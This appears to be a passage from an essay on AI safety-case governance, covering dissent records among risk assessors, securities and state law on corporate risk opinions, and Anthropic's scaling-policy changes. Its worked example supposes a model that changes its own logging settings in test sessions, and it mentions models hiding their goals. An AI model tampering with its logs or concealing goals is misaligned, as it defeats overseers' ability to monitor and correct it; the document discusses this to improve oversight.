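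A reader can use this record to argue with the company. At 95 percent confidence, sixty sessions without a failure are compatible with the model changing its logs in almost 5 percent of sessions. The chief executive must therefore be relying mainly on how the lock works, and a reviewer could ask to see the design. A reader who prefers the arithmetic mean can see that the company would have exceeded its own limit if it had used that.

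The chief executive should also have asked all six assessors for new estimates after the company installed the lock. Without them, nobody knows whether the lock reassured the assessor who wrote 1 percent or worried the one who wrote 0.1 percent.

The company could publish a shorter version that leaves out details an attacker might use and doesn't identify the objectors by their jobs. The board should receive the full record. Both versions should include the fact that one assessor would not have launched.

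### Lawsuits, leaks and blame

A company's lawyers will probably dislike this record, because after an accident a plaintiff could use it to show a jury that an expert had warned the chief executive, in writing, not to launch. But the warning would often exist anyway, in an email or a chat message with no answer beside it. A record at least shows that the chief executive took the objection seriously and had reasons for rejecting it. If the reasons were bad, the record will rightly hurt the company, and a company that is unwilling to launch with the objections written down should reconsider the launch.

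Objections can also leak. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion about whether the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The Associated Press reported on it in August 2014, while the NRC was still considering his appeal, which it rejected the next month. A leaked objection from an AI developer might help criminals evade its monitoring. The company can keep such details in a restricted annex and publish the rest of the disagreement, with the answer, before someone else publishes only part of it. Keeping no record may not prevent leaks either. The NRC study warns that employees who are afraid to raise concerns internally may take them to Congress, interest groups or the press.

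The strongest evidence that records make people less candid comes from the Federal Reserve. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that its policymakers became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings after they learned in 1993 that the transcripts would become public. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but they found better preparation too, and thought the benefits probably outweighed the harms.

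A company can avoid much of this harm by recording people's final positions and reasons but not the discussion itself. People can then think aloud, change their minds and ask naive questions. The NRC normally expects informal discussion before anyone files a form, which is sensible as long as a manager can't drag it out until after the launch.

Some employees may also object to protect themselves. If a model causes harm, the person who filed an objection looks wise, and if it doesn't, few people will remember the objection. Suppose 5 percent of a company's models are dangerous, and an assessor objects to all of those and to 90 percent of the safe ones. Her objection should raise the approver's estimate that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to only about 5.5 percent. If she objected to just 10 percent of the safe models, it would raise the estimate to about 34 percent.

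The company can discourage empty objections by asking each objector what she would do instead and what evidence would change her mind. It can also compare her objection with the estimate she gave privately at the start. It should not punish people whose objections turn out to be wrong, because most warnings about rare harms, including good ones, will not be followed by harm.

Approvers can use the record to avoid blame as well. A chief executive who had already decided to launch might point to a file of objections and answers as proof that she had listened. Requiring her to state her own belief makes this harder. The board can also ask her which objection came closest to changing her mind, since if she can't name one, she probably didn't read them carefully.

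## Holding the company to a published case

Outsiders can hold a company to its safety case only if they can tell its statements of fact from its opinions and promises. "Our monitoring recorded 98 percent of sessions over the past 90 days" is a statement of fact. "We believe the chance of serious harm within a year is below 1 percent" is an opinion, and "we will suspend the model if monitoring is down for more than 24 hours" is a promise.

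| | What makes it false or broken | Where the evidence is | Who can act in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | It was wrong when the company published it | Logs, audits, employees | California's attorney general, if it concerns catastrophic risk; investors, if it is in a securities filing |
| Opinion | The company did not hold it, or left out something important about its basis | Internal estimates, reviews and objections | The same people, but they have more to prove |
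| Promise | The company did not keep it while it was in force | The company's later conduct | The attorney general, if it is in the framework that California requires; customers, if it is in their contract; otherwise only critics and staff |

An accident does not make a company's opinion about risk false, because things with a 1 percent chance sometimes happen. A broken promise isn't a lie if the company meant it at the time. Some sentences combine an opinion with a factual claim. If a company writes that it is confident "because we monitor every internal session", but it monitors only nine in ten, it has made a false factual claim even if its confidence is sincere.

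### What the Supreme Court decided about opinions

The most useful legal guidance on company opinions comes from the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public, it filed the registration statement that US law requires, in which it said it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued, claiming that Omnicare's belief was wrong and that it had left out important facts, but not that anyone there had lied.

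Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected the argument that a mistaken opinion is a false statement. She imagined a chief executive who says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution on the market", without knowing that a rival has just released a sharper one. The executive's statement is true because she believes it. It would be false if she knew her TVs were second best, or if she added that they used a patented technology and they didn't.

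But Kagan held that even a sincere opinion can mislead by omission. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a registration statement will assume the company has asked a lawyer. The sentence misleads her if the company hasn't, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. The company need not mention every doubt, however. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, the company could leave out his view, even if he later proved right.

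The Court sent the case back to the lower courts. One of Omnicare's lawyers had allegedly warned that a particular contract carried a "heightened risk" of liability. The judges would have to consider his expertise, the other legal advice the company had, and the caveats elsewhere in the filing. The investors also had to identify specific missing facts, and complaining that Omnicare had not explained its reasoning was not enough.

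Justice Antonin Scalia thought this went too far. In his view, someone who hears an expert's opinion can assume only that the expert thinks she has investigated enough, not that the listener would agree. His objection has more force for AI than for contracts, because lawyers broadly agree on how to check a contract, while AI researchers don't agree on how much testing would justify the words "very low risk". The majority told courts to consider the customs of the industry, but the AI industry has hardly any customs for safety cases yet.

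### Applying the decision to a divided staff

Suppose the company with six assessors had published its belief that the risk was below 1 percent without mentioning the assessor who put it at 10 percent. Whether she resembles the junior lawyer depends on what she knows. If she had only read a summary and distrusted all such models, the company could probably have left out her estimate. But she had seen the model change its logging settings in 3 of 40 test sessions, which makes her objection more like a specialist's contrary advice. Her rank shouldn't matter much, because at an AI company the most junior engineer may be the one who ran the test.

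The wording matters too. The Supreme Court noted that "we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful count than "we have enough to meet demand". "0.75 percent" also suggests more rigour than "very low", so a company that got this figure by taking the median of six people's judgements should say so. The Court said that a company can avoid misleading investors by giving the basis for its opinion or by making clear how tentative the opinion is, and publishing the six estimates would do both.

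Under the decision, an executive who states an opinion she doesn't hold is not liable if the opinion happens to be correct. That makes sense when the purpose is to compensate investors, who have lost nothing, but it fits safety badly. An executive who calls a model safe while believing it is dangerous has taken a risk with other people's safety even if nothing goes wrong.

The decision concerns securities filings, not system cards or safety cases. It interprets a section of the Securities Act of 1933 that lets people who bought shares sue over a registration statement. A hospital that relied on a safety case, or a person harmed by the model, could not sue under that section. For them, the decision is useful only as a careful account of how reasonable people understand "we believe".

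In October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement for a sale of shares, with 93 pages of risks according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. A *Financial Times* headline listed by the CLS Blue Sky Blog gives a price of $83 a share on November 18. Investors who buy registered shares can test the opinions in the filing against the *Omnicare* rule.

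That rule does not cover Anthropic's risk reports and system cards unless the filing includes them. A separate rule, 10b-5, prohibits fraud in share trading and can cover statements made elsewhere, but investors have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless.

General warnings may protect a company less than it hopes. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns that its safeguards could be circumvented or accidentally disabled. If a company already knew its monitoring had been off for a month, a warning that this might happen could mislead people. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on similar grounds, because Alphabet had warned of possible privacy failures without disclosing a software bug it already knew about.

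A company that says nothing is often safer under fraud law. Langevoort (2019), in *Disasters and Disclosures*, explains that fraud law doesn't impose a general duty on companies to disclose the risks they know about, only a duty to say more when they have said enough about a particular kind of risk that leaving out the rest would mislead. A developer that publishes a detailed safety case therefore exposes itself to claims that a secretive rival avoids, which is a good argument for requiring all developers to publish something.

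### Whose belief counts as the company's

In the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that Omnicare was sincere, so the justices did not have to decide whose belief the word "we" described. An appeals court had faced a related question in 2014, when other investors accused Omnicare of fraud and had to prove what the company knew. The Washington Legal Foundation (2014), which filed a brief supporting Omnicare in the Supreme Court case, reports that the judges chose what they considered a middle ground. They would look at the state of mind of whoever made the statement, of anyone who drafted, reviewed or approved it or supplied information for it, and of senior managers and directors who tolerated it afterwards.

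In a safety case, that list would include the drafters, the internal reviewers and the head of monitoring. But the investors lost. Although three internal audits had found problems of varying seriousness, the investors had failed to connect these results to the top managers' public statements of belief, according to a commentary on JD Supra. An AI company's critics could have the same difficulty if a worrying test result never left the evaluation team.

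Other courts have been willing to infer knowledge in extreme cases. In 2008 Judge Richard Posner gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Somebody senior must have known, even if investors couldn't name them. A developer that claimed to monitor every session when it had no monitoring system would be in the same position. A disagreement about whether a model hides its goals is much less clear-cut.

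Fraud rules of this kind can reward an approver for staying ignorant. The *Omnicare* rule on omissions is stricter, because the Supreme Court asked whether an opinion "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession". Under that test, a warning in the company's files could count even if the chief executive never opened it. *We Believe* (Sale and Langevoort, 2016) argues that boards should take more responsibility for statements of opinion, particularly about legal compliance. An AI company's board could do this by asking to see the staff's objections before the company publishes its opinion.

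### California's law on safety claims

California's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026 and applies to safety claims whether or not the company sells shares. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the danger that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must not mislead people about whether they are following it.

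The law exempts a statement if the company both made it in good faith and was reasonable to make it in the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believes that monitoring works but has never asked the people who run it, her statement that it works may not have been reasonable. A dissent record could help her if it contained a serious answer to a serious objection, but an entry with only the words "considered and rejected" could hurt her.

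*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Only large developers face it, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would probably fear the publicity more than the fine, since it takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

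SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage serious safety incidents when they report the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. It is broader than Anthropic's channel for breaches of its policy, because employees can report a danger even if no policy has been breached. But an assessor who only thinks her colleagues' estimate is too low might not qualify for protection. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protection, although an outside tester may know more about a model's failures than most employees.

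A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. The Supreme Court dismissed a similar worry in *Omnicare* because companies have strong reasons to talk about what they want to sell. That argument is weaker here because warnings about catastrophic risk attract few customers.

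In California, Section 22757.12 requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years and, where they can, describe and justify the redactions. The section doesn't require them to mention disagreement among their staff.

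### New York, Illinois, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework from January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor can check facts, such as the share of sessions a company recorded, and whether the company kept its promises, such as suspending a model on time. She can't easily certify an opinion about catastrophe, but she could check whether the company's own experts shared it.

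The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information when it asks for documents. That rule could make a developer more candid with officials than with the public, because it covers answers to the Commission but not blog posts.

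An official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it doesn't have to prove intent. The investigation doesn't show that any of these developers deceived consumers.

Also in September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. But if a developer falsely claimed to have appointed an auditor for catastrophic risks under the accord, California could treat the claim as a false statement about how the developer manages those risks.

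### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy shows how hard it can be to hold a company to a promise. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not provide the safeguards they required. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI, Anthropic now recommends measures for the whole industry to keep risks low and says it will "strive to advance" those recommendations, but does not commit to following them on its own.

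Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this broke a promise people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, who later co-wrote the internal review of Anthropic's pilot report, publicly rebuked a critic who had called the conditions for a pause unclear. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

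Version 2 of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 goes further, because Anthropic can now cross a threshold first. In a second post, he adds that Anthropic commits to making a "strong argument" for safety only when it is in the lead, and that Anthropic would presumably judge the argument's strength itself.

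Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He argues that the world would probably not be safer if one company paused while its competitors continued. He also says a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped develop the idea of such policies.

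Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Anyone who judged that a model had crossed the threshold might therefore have forced the company to stop.

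Karnofsky's best argument is that employees are less likely to give an honest estimate if their answer could shut down their employer. But the argument applies to any limit that has consequences, including a 1 percent limit on the risk from a launch. A company can keep its limits and reduce the pressure by having someone with no stake in the launch collect the estimates.

Karnofsky thinks the original designers also expected clearer evidence than they got. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk from a model was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer could spend years unable to show that the risk is either low or high, and he doubts pausing during that time would persuade governments to act. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the pilot report, likewise says Anthropic misjudged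 how the political environment would develop.

The two sides partly agree. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule, and Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy. They object to what happened in the years before, when people joined Anthropic or stopped criticising it partly because of the promise. The company had let people think the promise couldn't change, and having a good reason to change it doesn't excuse that.

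California's law would not have prevented the change. A large developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could weaken a promise on June 1, launch a model on June 2 and wait until July 1 to publish the change and its justification. Anthropic also describes its scaling policy as voluntary and has published a separate compliance framework for California.

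Legal duties may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic calls the targets in its new safety roadmap "public goals" instead of commitments, and Mowshowitz wonders whether it did so to avoid violating state laws. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company does disclose in its share filing that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, though it will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally. People can plan around a promise more easily when its conditions are stated.

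### When staff promise more than the company does

Anthropic can't easily dismiss its employees' assurances about its policy, although an employee's assurance is not normally the company's position. The company had written the commitment to pause into the policy, senior staff repeated it, and the company benefited when people believed the assurances. If managers know that employees are giving outsiders a stronger impression than the text supports, and do nothing, the company shares the blame. American law has a similar principle, apparent authority, under which a company can be bound by what its agent says if the company's own conduct led the listener to reasonably believe that the agent could speak for it.

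Suppose a safety case allows the company to suspend a model when monitoring has been down for more than 24 hours. A sales engineer tells a hospital, "We'd switch it off within the hour", and the hospital doesn't prepare for anything longer. When monitoring fails, the company leaves the model running for 20 hours. The company has followed its safety case, but its employee has misled the hospital. The hospital should have asked for the one-hour limit in its contract, and the company should have corrected the engineer as soon as it heard about the claim.

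The engineer may have been sincere. She probably knew what her own team intended to do, but not what the chief executive would decide under pressure from a large customer. She could have said, "The written limit is 24 hours. My team aims for one hour, but it isn't our decision." An employee asked about a pause could say, "Our current policy requires one, but our leaders can change the policy." These answers are less reassuring, but the speakers' colleagues won't have to explain them away later.

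### Checking a published case

The version history is a good place to start. Anthropic lists the earlier versions of its policy with the dates they took effect, and provides marked-up comparisons for several of them. It doesn't list a comparison for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves.

Comparing these dates with launch dates can show whether a company changed a standard shortly before releasing a model under it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the standard to fit the model, but it is a reason to ask whether the model would have met the old one.

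The case should name its approver and record whether that person believes the conclusion or only found the document adequate. It also helps to know who can overrule the approver. For example, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would make the Trust's approval a weaker safeguard.

Checking the scope means finding out which model, uses and harms the case covers. A company could shorten its list of dangers and then truthfully report a very low risk from each one that remains. Mowshowitz found that version 3.0 no longer covered cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons. A bank worried about hacking would learn little from a report based on version 3.0's list.

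The case should also have an expiry date or name the events that would end it, such as a new tool that lets the model act on its own. If it has neither, readers should assume that it applies only to the model as it was on the day of publication. They should also save a dated copy, since the company can edit its website.

A company's published corrections are usually a good sign. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of its lapses had created more than minimal risk, though this was its own assessment. A reader can also check whether a company has fixed errors that outsiders found, such as the survey answer that METR said Anthropic had miscounted.

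Finally, readers can ask the company what an unclear sentence means. After version 3.0 came out, some pointed out that Anthropic's threshold for automated research could refer either to faster AI progress or to more productive researchers. Within six weeks, Anthropic confirmed that it meant faster progress and changed the text.
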